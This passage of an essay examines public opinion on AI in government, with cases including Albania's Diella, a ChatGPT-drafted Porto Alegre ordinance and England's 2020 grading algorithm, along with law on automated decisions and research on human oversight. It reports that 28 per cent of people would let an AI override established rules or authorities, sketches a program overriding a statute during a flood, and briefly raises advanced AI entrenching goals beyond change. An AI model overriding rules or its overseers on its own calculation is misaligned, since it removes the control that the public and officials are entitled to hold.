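| Everyday administration | 45.4% | 27.2% |
| Rules for online content | 40.9% | 22.2% |

CleanTechnica reported that almost half of people would like an AI model to help them make decisions about local services such as taxes and permits. It then asked in alarm whether people would really "rather let some AI agent set tax policy", treating help with a decision about taxes as the power to set them.

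In the same survey, support fell as AI took on more of a citizen's role. About 31 per cent were comfortable with an AI generating their arguments, 27 per cent with it representing those arguments, and fewer than 10 per cent with it attending a meeting in their place. Only 13.5 per cent would base new policy or rules on common ground identified by an AI. People would accept a lot of help at the first two steps of machine involvement, where the machine advises and drafts, but many wanted to speak for themselves even at those steps.

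A more representative survey in Germany found people less enthusiastic about AI's help with public discussions of political questions. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in February 2025. They described 12 tasks involved in running these discussions, including choosing topics, summarising contributions and checking facts. Each person read about six of the tasks, three done by a human and three by an AI, and after each one rated how interested they would be in joining such a discussion.

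People were less interested when an AI did the work, and they expected the discussion to be worse. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this an "AI penalty". The penalty was small, with an AI lowering average interest by 0.3 from about 4, while individual answers typically lay about 2 points from the average. People who saw large benefits in AI, worried little about its risks or thought it could develop a personality or morals showed hardly any penalty.

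The German results may differ from those of the Global Dialogues because the German survey was representative, while the Global Dialogues participants were mostly young people who spend a lot of time online. The AI in the Global Dialogues also explained an issue to one person, who then decided, whereas in several of the German tasks it mediated between people. A driver might want a chatbot to explain the new tariff to her but not to reduce her complaint to one line before the council reads it.

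The results for individual tasks partly support this explanation. Germans preferred humans for many tasks that involve processing people's arguments, such as summarising them, but accepted AI about as readily as a human for checking facts. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch find this surprising because current AI should be better at organising arguments than at establishing facts. But the result makes sense if people care more about who interprets what they said than about who checks a fact such as a traffic count.

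### Unwillingness to be ruled

Starke and Lünich tested how people would judge a political decision that an AI made alone. In April 2019 they gave 572 people in an online panel a short text about how the European Union divides up its annual budget. Everyone saw the same chart of the spending, but the text named one of three decision-makers:

- politicians in the EU's institutions, as at present;
- an AI system alone;
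- an AI system that suggested a budget, which the politicians then passed.

The participants rated the process for input legitimacy (for example, how far "people like me could influence the decision-making process"), throughput legitimacy (for example, whether the process was fair) and output legitimacy (for example, whether it would achieve aims such as protecting the environment). Starke and Lünich had publicly registered their predictions beforehand, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

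The AI system on its own scored lowest on all three kinds of legitimacy. On the five-point scale, it scored below the politicians by about half a point for giving people a say and about a third of a point for a fair process. The mixed arrangement did as well as the politicians on process and results, but worse on giving people a say. All the scores for giving people a say were low, with the politicians highest at 1.9 out of 5.

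The AI alone scored 3.15 for achieving the EU's aims, against 3.37 for the politicians. Starke and Lünich had expected the AI to score higher than the politicians, and the mixed arrangement to score higher still. The difference is small, but the budget was the same in both cases, so people expected less from the same plan when they thought a machine had made it. A city might therefore have trouble using good results to win drivers over to its model, if they judge the results partly by who produced them.

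The experiment has clear limits. The panel wasn't representative, 59 per cent of participants had been to university, and in 2019 few people had used anything like today's AI systems. Participants also knew the AI arrangements were imaginary.

The Global Dialogues found a similar refusal seven years later, among people who were much more comfortable with AI. 65.8 per cent said AI should never set the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6 per cent said it should never set a criminal sentence, even if it decided more accurately than humans in both cases. 36.6 per cent thought AI could make better decisions than their representatives. The people who most wanted AI to decide for them would make up only about a tenth of that group, even if they all belonged to it.

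These people seem to agree with Estlund that knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to rule. One of the most widely supported explanations in Round 9 was that humans should decide because the decision affects them and doesn't affect AI. At least 45 per cent of every demographic group agreed with it. This is a reason to refuse even a perfect machine, because it still wouldn't be affected by its decisions.

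But people also refuse to rely on AI alone when nobody is being governed. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans how they would want their medical scans read if AI had proved more accurate than humans. 3 per cent wanted AI alone, 14 per cent wanted a human alone, and 81 per cent wanted both. These answers can't come from a belief about political authority, because a scan binds nobody. People may want a second opinion, or they may doubt the pollster's premise that the AI is more accurate. Either reason could also explain part of the refusal to let AI make laws.

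Support for rule by AI also depends heavily on how the question is worded. According to *Democracy and AI*, 28 per cent of people agreed that an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. That is over seven times the share who most wanted an AI to decide for them. Someone could easily support an occasional override while preferring that people make most decisions. If a flood made the congestion model return a charge of 48, she might want the program to override the statute for a day so that people could fetch their relatives, but still want the council to decide everything else.

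In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, about 8 in 10 US adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Majorities of Democrats and Republicans agreed. But "human control" can mean many things. A truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press talked about the film *Terminator*, in which robots come back to kill people. Someone with that in mind could want strict control of AI and still not object to a model that sets a congestion charge, as long as the council could switch it off.

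The poll also shows that people can distrust politicians and still want human control. About 4 in 10 Americans trusted neither main party to handle AI, but 8 in 10 wanted the government to keep AI under control, so many people must have held both views.

### Accepting a decision after losing

Most surveys ask people what they want before a decision is made. A government also needs the people who lose to accept the result, which political scientists call losers' consent. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested, in an experiment with 181 Americans, whether AI could help secure this consent.

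1. About half the participants first talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on work.
2. Everyone voted on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour.
3. About half the participants, some of whom had taken the interview and some of whom had not, saw a map of other people's views. An AI had predicted these views from the interviews, and participants could listen to the people behind them explain their experiences.
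4. Everyone learned the result of each vote. The researchers had invented the results so that every participant always lost.

Among people who hadn't taken the interview, those who saw the map trusted the result much more than those who didn't, by 0.71 standard deviations. Their willingness to abide by the result rose only about half as much, and the evidence for that rise was weaker. The map had little effect on what people thought of the proposals. They still disagreed with the decision, but many found it easier to understand how it was reached.

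The interview made people feel more heard, but among those who took it, the map raised trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people had invested more in the process and so reacted more strongly when they lost. One participant admitted that a favourable result would mean "they must have listened", while an unfavourable one would feel like being ignored. This fits Engel's finding that people wanted a say mainly to get the result they liked.

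In this experiment, the AI interviewed people, predicted their views and helped to display them, but it didn't decide anything. The announced result was supposedly a majority vote. The experiment is therefore evidence about people's willingness to let AI help them make a decision. A driver who accepts a charge because she has heard an asthmatic neighbour explain why he voted for it might not accept the same charge from a model that isn't part of her community.

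The increase in trust is also uncomfortable, because Fulay and colleagues chose who appeared on the map to make it agree with the invented result. A participant who supported a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it. This was a reasonable way to study people who had all lost, but the map made people trust a result that no vote had produced. A council could similarly choose which residents drivers heard from, and greater acceptance of the charge would not be evidence that the council had decided fairly.

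### What stated preferences leave out

Telling a pollster that you would attend a public meeting takes much less effort than attending one. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected people with little money or time to be less interested in taking part, but income and young children made no difference, and people in full-time jobs were slightly more interested than others. The researchers suggest that shortages of time and money matter more when people actually have to take part. People who say they would reject a machine's decision may also not follow through, because rejecting it might mean spending evenings at council meetings or voting for a party they otherwise dislike.

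People may also feel differently once they have used a system. The Germans only read descriptions of AI running a discussion. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch cite a 2024 experiment by Tessler and colleagues in which people were more satisfied with AI's help in a discussion than with a human's. They argue that first impressions still matter because most people invited to such a discussion won't have tried AI in that role. That is a good argument about voluntary discussions, but a congestion charge is compulsory, and after paying it for a year, drivers would be judging something they knew well.

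Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to have removed the reluctance. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72 per cent of American adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 per cent in November 2024, but that Americans are far less comfortable with AI making decisions about them. But using a chatbot is different from living under a model's decisions, so these results don't show how people would feel about a congestion charge set by a model that had worked well for ten years.

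The word "AI" also covers very different things, and its meaning keeps changing. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* lists this among the difficulties of studying public opinion. When people in 2019 considered letting AI run their country, some may have pictured a calculator and others a robot. Unless the question describes the system, a pollster can't tell whether someone who said yes would accept a model that charged her 8 to drive to work.

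People put up with many arrangements they wouldn't choose. When asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 8.4 per cent of Round 9 participants chose a human deciding on their behalf. Yet this is roughly what elected representatives do, and most people who live under them pay their taxes and obey the law without much resistance. So the fact that only 3.7 per cent chose AI doesn't prove that people would resist being ruled by a machine.

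Fagan's claim that public resistance will keep AI in an assisting role therefore holds only if many people both prefer that role and care enough to act on the preference. Surveys that record only agreement or disagreement can't measure how much people care. A resident may sincerely say that AI should never set the rules and still vote for a council that lets a model set a charge, because the council also promised to repair the school roof.

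Attitudes to AI may also change. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch write that people could turn against AI if it takes their jobs, warm to it if it improves their lives, or come to see it as so ordinary that their opinion of it no longer affects whether they take part in a discussion that uses it. In the last case, a driver might object that a charge of 8 is too high without wondering whether a person or a program set it.

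## What governments have handed to AI, and what resistance changed

Most people polled about how they would feel being governed by a machine have never experienced it. Since 2020, however, several governments have let algorithms draft laws or decide cases, or have promised to, and people have reacted. Announcements don't reliably show how much a machine decides. A system's place on the five-step scale depends on what would have happened if no human had acted.

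| Case | What officials announced | What the machine did | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania, public tenders (2025–26) | It would decide them all | No known decision | None so far |
| Porto Alegre, an ordinance (2023) | Nothing until it was law | Wrote the draft | 2 |
| United Arab Emirates, lawmaking (2025) | It would suggest and draft laws | Advice and drafts, under the plan | 1 and 2 |
| United States, federal rules (2025–26) | It would draft rules and find others to repeal | Advice and drafts | 1 and 2 |
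| England, school grades (2020) | It would keep grades comparable with earlier years | Set grades, subject to appeal | 4 |

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his new cabinet. Diella had started that January as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's website for certificates and other services. The state's information technology agency, AKSHI, developed and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). Diella has no ministry, staff or budget of its own. When parliament approved the cabinet, the government played a recorded speech in which Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress, promised decisions free of favouritism and corruption.

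Rama said that Diella would gradually take over every decision on public tenders, in which companies compete for government contracts. He called Albania a "nation of cousins", where everybody knows somebody, whereas a machine has no relatives to favour. Some decisions on tenders are technical, such as whether a bidder holds the right licence, but others are political, such as how much extra a city will pay to buy school meals from local farms. If a machine awarded contracts that involved such political decisions without human approval, Albania would have reached at least step three.

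But Rama also said that the government was not making Diella responsible for governing or for final decisions. Digi24, a Romanian news site, quotes him as saying that Diella's job was to process data and return answers quickly, which it did better than people. On that description, Diella would only advise, at step one. The president's decrees appointing the government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", and didn't hand any tenders to Diella.

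A year later, in September 2026, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network looked into Diella's work on tenders and couldn't establish what it did. The head of the public procurement agency told the network that the project was still in development and that its technical specifications were barely finished. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana quoted by ABC Color, called Diella a standard electronic service with a human face and a name.

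Diella does real work on e-Albania, and its role there grew in the autumn of 2026. Rama presented a new version on 31 October. Before then, people mostly had to find the right service and fill in the forms themselves. Tv Klan's *Kryeministri Rama* reports that they can now ask for what they need in ordinary speech, and that for 19 services a single spoken request produces the document.

In *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, Kalemi (2026) reported on 17 November that the avatar had presented a new system of centralised public purchasing. 24 Ore quotes the speech at length under the same title. According to the speech, Diella's work since January 2025 amounted to more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 officially sealed documents, and the new version was handling 20,000 interactions a day, more than four times the average since January 2025. These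 are the government's own figures, and if each message counts as an interaction, Diella has helped far fewer people than they suggest.

Nobody has to approve each of these interactions, so parts of the service may be at step four. But Diella has taken on clerical work and, as far as we know, no political decisions. Rama has also come to describe Diella more in these terms. At the United Nations in September 2026, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he said his government had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable.

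#### The agency and the actress

Meanwhile, prosecutors had accused the people in charge of Diella of rigging tenders, which Diella was supposed to prevent. They put AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy under house arrest. Digi24 reports that the allegations in the wider case include kidnapping and intimidating a technology entrepreneur to make him withdraw a bid. The authorities have frozen more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. There is no sign that anybody used Diella to commit a crime.

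The case weakens Rama's argument about cousins, because although a machine has no relatives, the officials who choose its data, write its instructions and buy its servers do. If the allegations are true, a corrupt official who could no longer pick the winner directly might still have been able to adjust the program that picked it. The case doesn't show whether AI can judge tenders well, since Diella hadn't judged any.

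Diella's face and voice belong to an actress, Anila Bisha, who sued the government early in 2026. She had agreed to appear as the assistant on e-Albania and learned from the television news that the assistant had been made a minister. Newsit, a Greek news site, reports that her contract ended on 31 December 2025 and that she asked a court to stop the government from using her image during the case. She also wants €1 million in compensation. In Flash.gr's *Αλβανίδα ηθοποιός κατά Ράμα*, she says that people who dislike the prime minister now hate her too. The government called the suit nonsense but welcomed the chance to settle the matter in court.

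Bisha's complaint concerns her likeness and the limits of her consent. If she won, the government could give Diella another face and keep the same program. The case does show one way a promotion can happen without consent, since the government changed what Diella was for, and Bisha and the public found out afterwards.

#### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the passages about Diella in the president's decrees. The Court rejected their petition on 8 October 2026, mostly on procedural grounds. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) prints the Court's reasons in full. The passages concerned one person, the prime minister, so they weren't a general rule the Court could review. The petitioners couldn't complain of a conflict between branches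 of government because they weren't a party to one. Diella didn't hold an office, so the Court couldn't examine whether it was eligible for one.

The Court published its full reasoning a month later. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes its description of the virtual minister as a computer program with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. The Court also held that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. Whoever holds the power by law stays responsible for what the tool does. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) lists the Court's conditions for using AI in government, including a clear legal basis, human oversight and a way to suspend the system if somebody may have tampered with its data.

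Two judges dissented, arguing that a minister has to be a human being who can bear political and legal responsibility, and that presenting a program as one conflicts with the law on how the government is organised. They rejected the idea that the title was only a matter of image, according to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026). A third judge agreed with the result but thought the majority had discussed questions nobody had raised.

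The opposition lost its case, but neither the majority nor the dissenters treated Diella as a real minister. The ruling also makes it harder to hand decisions to a program, because an official who let Diella choose the winner of a tender would still have to answer for the choice. The Court was considering two decrees, however, so it didn't have to decide what would happen if parliament passed a law making a program's output binding.

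#### A second system, and checks by hand

At the presentation in November 2026, Rama announced that a second system, Gjoni, would soon join Diella and focus on a range of purchasing procedures. He also withdrew the part of the government's original idea under which the process would be "closed off on Diella's screen", and said that anyone with concerns could follow it and check it by hand. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, Rama explains that losing bidders will at first want to see every page for themselves. He hopes they will eventually believe that the winners deserved to win.

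Losers' consent is especially hard to get here because a company that loses a contract has money at stake and can hire lawyers. Letting the company inspect the file may help, if someone has the power to change the result when the company finds a mistake.

Albania is also trying out AI in the legal departments of its administration and plans to extend it to every level, according to a Bulgarian news report, *Албания подготвя национална програма за изкуствен интелект*. Unlike Diella, these tools have no avatar or cabinet seat, but they could easily come to matter more, since legal departments help write the rules that everyone else follows.

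### Drafts that humans still had to pass

The Brazilian law written by AI is a minor ordinance of the city of Porto Alegre. Thieves had been stealing water meters, and a city councillor, Ramiro Rosário, wanted to stop the city from charging residents for new ones. He gave ChatGPT a 49-word request and got back a complete draft with a justification. He didn't disclose that ChatGPT had written it until after the council passed it unanimously in October 2023 and the mayor signed it.

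He has said that some of the ideas came from ChatGPT, such as a 30-day deadline for the city to replace a stolen meter. A deadline is a political choice, since somebody has to pay for faster repairs. But the councillors could read it and vote against it, even though they didn't know where it came from. The council's president at first called the episode a dangerous precedent and later said that such drafting would become a trend. The ordinance stayed in force.

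The United Arab Emirates announced a much larger plan in April 2025. Its cabinet approved a new office that would use AI to connect federal and local laws with court judgments and public services, track the effects of each law, and suggest amendments. Officials expected this to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. Two months later the government announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026.

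The system is advisory, which puts it at step one even if it has a seat at the table, and humans must still approve any amendment it suggests before it becomes law. Public resistance probably has little to do with this limit. The hereditary rulers of the Emirates' seven states hold federal power, and the national assembly can advise them but can't block their laws. Rulers who don't have to share power with voters have no obvious reason to surrender it to a program, though they may welcome one that drafts laws quickly.

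In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that a body President Trump had set up to cut spending and regulation had built an AI tool to find US federal rules that no statute required. The body hoped to remove about half of some 200,000 rules. The housing department had already used the tool on more than 1,000 sections of its regulations. In January 2026 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported that the Department of Transportation planned to write new rules with Google's Gemini and had used it on an aviation rule. The department's chief lawyer told staff that rules needed to be "good enough" rather than perfect.

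An American agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, consider the public's comments and give reasons for the final version, and a court can strike the rule down if the reasons are poor. A draft by Gemini therefore has no force until officials adopt it. This procedure protects people better against a bad rule than against a missing one. If an AI tool wrongly marks a safety rule as unnecessary and the agency repeals it, the people it protected may not notice until there is an accident.

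Machines have come closer to making decisions in public health insurance. Schneier and Sanders describe a Medicare programme that pays companies to use AI to identify and quickly reject requests for treatment that the government considers wasteful. Medicare's administrators say that a clinician has to confirm each refusal, which would keep the programme at step one. Officials had already made the political decision when they chose to reward refusals. Schneier and Sanders point out that officials could have used the same technology to approve necessary treatment faster.

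### The grades that England withdrew

England's grading algorithm did much more than draft. When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the government cancelled the A-levels, the exams that decide which university most applicants can attend. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, told the exam regulator, Ofqual, to keep the distribution of grades similar to that of earlier years. Ofqual expected that teachers left to themselves would be generous, so it did the following:

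1. Teachers proposed a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject from best to worst.
2. A model predicted how many of each grade the school should get, based mainly on its results in the previous three years and on how this year's pupils had done in earlier exams.
3. The model handed out these grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

If one history pupil in ten at a school usually got an A, and a class of 20 was much like the classes before it, the two top-ranked pupils got an A. The third got a B at best, however good her essays were and whatever grade her teacher had proposed. The model had too little information to do this for very small classes, so it used the teachers' grades for them. Private schools had more of these classes, and their share of top grades rose more than that of state schools.

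Results came out on 13 August, and nearly 40 per cent of grades were lower than teachers had proposed. The grades took effect without anyone deciding each one, and schools could appeal only on narrow grounds, which makes this step four. Keeping the distribution steady was a political decision. It protected the value of earlier pupils' grades and helped universities compare applicants, but it disadvantaged pupils who would have beaten their school's record.

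Pupils protested outside the education department, some chanting obscenities about the algorithm. On 17 August, four days after the results, Ofqual and Williamson gave each pupil the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. The head of Ofqual resigned the same month. When the government cancelled exams again in 2021, Williamson promised to trust teachers rather than algorithms, and teachers set the grades.

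The victory over statistics was only partial. Exams returned in 2022, and in ordinary years Ofqual has long used pupils' earlier results to help examiners decide how many marks an A requires. These statistics also keep grades comparable from year to year, and hardly anyone protests against them. A pupil who sits an exam can still beat her school's record by writing better answers, which pupils in 2020 had no chance to do.

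### What the law forbids

European law gives people some protection against decisions like this. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR still applied in England in 2020, but Ofqual considered that its grades weren't automated decisions, because teachers had ranked the pupils and people at the exam boards issued the results.

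Because Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a public body might seem able to avoid it by adding a human who approves everything. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. On this reading, Article 22 can apply at step one, roughly where Ford thought the danger began.

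Article 22 limits legislatures much less. It allows solely automated decisions when a contract requires them, when the person explicitly consents, or when a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. A parliament that wants a model to decide can therefore pass a law permitting it. The article also protects people only from decisions about them individually, so it has less bearing on broader, more political decisions. It might help a driver if a model refused her an exemption from the congestion charge, but probably not if the model doubled the charge for everyone, because that decision would not be about her in particular.

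The EU's AI Act instead regulates the AI system itself. Providers of "high-risk" AI must design it so that people can oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice if they are relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The list of high-risk uses includes grading students, deciding on welfare benefits and helping judges to interpret the law. It doesn't include drafting statutes, awarding public contracts or setting a congestion charge.

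This duty was supposed to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it shortly beforehand, as the National Law Review reported that July in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to most of the uses on the list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, a European who wants a human to look at a decision has to rely mainly on Article 22, national law and the courts.

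Aziz Huq, who wrote *Artificially Intelligent Regulation* with Cuéllar, doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he argues that humans aren't always more accurate than machines, and can't always give their real reasons because they often don't know why they reached a judgement. A well-designed automated procedure can also let people correct their data, while a hurried official may listen to nobody. Huq concludes that a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision would often serve people better.

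A model is well calibrated if outcomes happen about as often as it predicts. Of 100 claimants it gives a 30 per cent chance of having committed fraud, about 30 should have done so. For a benefit claim, this seems a better protection than a tired official with a hundred files. But calibration can only be checked against a right answer, and political decisions, such as where to set the age of criminal responsibility, don't have one. Huq's doubts therefore largely don't apply to them.

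### Who or what changed the machine's role

People changed or abandoned several of these plans. The likeliest causes differ from case to case, and public resistance does not seem to explain them all.

| Change | Likeliest main cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| England dropped its calculated grades (2020) | Public resistance | Four days of protest, and no court ruling |
| Albania didn't give tenders to Diella (2025–26) | The system wasn't ready | Specifications barely finished after a year |
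| Albania promised checks by hand (2026) | Distrust among bidders | Rama's own explanation |

The evidence that resistance changed a decision is strongest in England. Lawyers had threatened to sue, but no judge had ruled. The model had done what Williamson asked, keeping the distribution of grades fairly close to that of earlier years, and pupils were protesting against exactly that. Scotland had given up a similar system two days before the English results, which made it harder for ministers in London to argue that their own was indispensable.

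The pupils blamed the algorithm, but they might have been just as angry if a committee had lowered two grades in five. They were also unusually well placed to win, because they all got their results on the same morning, each could compare her grade with the one her teacher had proposed, and the government could satisfy nearly everyone by raising grades. That left universities with too many students and later applicants competing for the remaining places. Congress cancelled cuts to doctors' fees in much the same circumstances, though no AI was involved.

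There was plenty of resistance in Albania, but little of it seems to have affected Diella. Opposition parties held large, sometimes violent protests in January and February 2026, demanding that Rama resign over corruption in his government. Prosecutors had charged the deputy prime minister over infrastructure tenders, charges she denies, and the Constitutional Court left her suspension from office in force, as Tirana Times' *Deputy Prime Minister Resuspended By Court Ruling* (2026) reports. Afterwards the government gave Diella more to do and announced Gjoni. The corruption scandal at AKSHI damaged the project's reputation but did not end it, and the Constitutional Court let the decrees stand.

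The promise of manual checks is the best Albanian evidence for Fagan's claim that resistance keeps AI in an assisting role. Rama said the reason was distrust among losing bidders, and he had less reason to invent that than to claim everything was going to plan. But the resistance he described came from companies that could lose money, and he responded to it before the system had awarded any known contract.

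A few organised groups can also stop a system through the courts, even when it has aroused little public anger. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine people's records and flag those who might be committing benefit fraud. Civil rights groups and a trade union campaigned against it and took the government to court. In February 2020 a court in The Hague found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. The government didn't appeal, and SyRI ended.

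In Porto Alegre, the Emirates and the American agencies, AI has stayed at the first two steps, as Fagan predicts, and there has been no reversal. Resistance isn't needed to explain this. A city council has to vote, an agency has to adopt its rules, and rulers prefer to make decisions themselves. These arrangements predate any opinions about AI. The record therefore fits Fagan's prediction about AI's role better than it fits his explanation.

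These cases, like the laws tied to formulas, are the ones that became news. If a model had quietly taken over a decision in a provincial benefits office, that case would be missing here, and it would be evidence against him.

Resistance can also lead politicians to hide their use of AI instead of giving it up, as happened in Porto Alegre. Rosário didn't tell the council he had used ChatGPT because he was sure its members would otherwise have refused even to vote on his proposed ordinance.

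## How decisions can pass to machines, and stay there, without a vote

Porto Alegre's councillors voted on an ordinance without knowing that ChatGPT had drafted it. Decisions can also pass to a machine without any vote. Suppose that the official who approves each new congestion charge stops reading the figures, the engineers who understood the model retire, and residents get used to paying. The council could still repeal the statute, and most residents would still tell a pollster that they want humans to make the rules. Fagan's two claims would therefore both seem to hold, even though the model was setting the charge.

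The mildest version of this objection is that a machine keeps its power because software is tedious to change. The most extreme is that advanced AI enforces its founders' goals so well that nobody can ever change them. The evidence is much better for the mild version, but only the extreme one contradicts Fagan's first claim outright.

### A programmer's reading of the law

Lawmakers often regulate software by telling developers to build legal requirements into it. *Regulation by Design and the Governance of Technological Futures* (Almada, 2023) examines this practice in European Union law. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires high-risk systems to be accurate enough for their purpose, but leaves designers to decide what "accurate enough" means. One designer might build the most accurate system she can, while another might settle for a less accurate one that its users can understand. Both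 may comply, although the two systems will treat some people differently.

The program's designer is often unelected, but their reading of the law then stays in force for as long as the program runs unchanged. Almada calls this "interpretive entrenchment". He points out that a constitution entrenches only a text, which is usually general enough for later generations to reinterpret.

Suppose a court rules that a private car taking a woman in labour to hospital is an emergency vehicle. The city's program recognises only the number plates on the ambulance, fire and police registers, so the city has to change it. Almada describes several obstacles that could delay such a change for years:

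- The city may have bought the part that checks number plates, and have neither the right nor the skill to alter it.
- The program may be too big to rebuild, or its work too important to interrupt. Some businesses and public bodies still depend on mainframe computers from the 1970s or earlier.
- The people who understood the program may have retired or died.
- A replacement may have to behave as the old program did, so the new programmers copy the three registers.

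In the last case, the first programmer's reading outlives the program itself.

This is de facto entrenchment, but it is usually modest. England's education ministers abandoned their grading model in four days, and Ethereum's users reversed the DAO's losses in 33 days. People can change software quickly if enough of them are angry. Almada accepts that a small, simple system may entrench very little, and that stability can be welcome. He suggests remedies such as building programs from separately replaceable modules, recalling dangerous software as manufacturers recall cars, and recording what engineers know before they retire. His article explains how outdated readings can persist, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

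But people don't get angry about a choice they haven't noticed. *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law* (2021) borrows an analogy from Richard Susskind, a writer on technology and the legal profession. Someone playing Patience with real cards can break a rule to see whether the game improves, but the computer version doesn't allow the forbidden move. Similarly, drivers who have only known the three registers may come to think that these define "emergency vehicle", and never ask the council to vote on the definition.

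### Judges who never retire

A law can also change because new people apply it. Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, point out that a human judiciary keeps changing without anyone planning it. Judges age, learn and have experiences that no lawmaker foresaw, and eventually they retire or die and are replaced. On a court of nine judges where one leaves every two years, a majority will be new after ten years. If the new judges think differently about emergencies, the law on emergencies will probably change even if the legislature does nothing. A program that decided the same cases would keep applying its old reading until somebody chose to update it.

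Keeping a human judge beside the program may not prevent this. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, argues that turning legal rules into algorithms gives them "a new kind of permanency" even in a system that combines humans and AI. Courts in countries such as Britain and the United States already lean towards the past because they follow earlier decisions. She expects AI to strengthen that tendency until the law stagnates and judges lose some of their legitimacy.

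The opposite problem now seems at least as likely. A court that relied on a commercial language model might get several new versions during one judge's tenure. Each version could interpret "emergency" differently, and the change would apply to every case at once, on a date the company chose. Turnover among judges is slow and public, and in many countries elected politicians have a say in who replaces them. Switching to AI could remove that control, whether the model changed too little or too much.

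Re and Solow-Niederman also expect AI to change what people want from a court, which bears on Fagan's second claim. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, their article distinguishes "equitable justice", in which a judge uses discretion to fit the decision to the person, from "codified justice", which applies a standard procedure to everyone. AI makes codified justice easier to provide, and people who grow up with it may come to care more about consistency and less about mercy. They would then stop resisting AI judges even though no one had answered their parents' objections.

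Codified justice is older than AI, and its history suggests that such a change needn't be permanent. In 1987 American federal judges began to sentence offenders under guidelines with a table that gave a range of months based on the seriousness of the crime and the offender's record. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, on grounds related to the right to a jury, and judges regained much of their discretion, which they still knew how to use after eighteen years.

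Courts have meanwhile begun to use AI without much public discussion. The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026) reports on a review by Daniel Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen, which found that courts already use AI for both administrative and judicial tasks. Judges still sign the decisions, but in *The art of judging in the era of AI* (2026), the California judge Schwartz warns of "discretion flattening", in which a persuasive AI analysis leaves the judge less room for independent judgment. She expects this to become a bigger risk than obvious mistakes as AI improves.

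### Whether officials catch the machine's mistakes

Governments often respond to such worries by requiring a human to check the machine's output. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed about 40 of these policies and found that they assume people can do this checking, though research suggests that people can't.

One reason is lack of time. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green says that overseers have many cases and tight schedules. An official who has 50 files a day and a model that is wrong 2 per cent of the time will see about one mistake a day. She has roughly nine minutes for each file, and about 49 of her 50 checks will turn out to have been unnecessary.

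A wrong suggestion can mislead even experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
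| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced doctors, with the X-ray in front of them, got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

Officials have done better in a real public service. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child protection hotline decide which reports to investigate, and a program shows them a risk score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a period when a fault made the program calculate some scores wrongly. The workers were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They didn't catch every mistake, but their judgement clearly helped.

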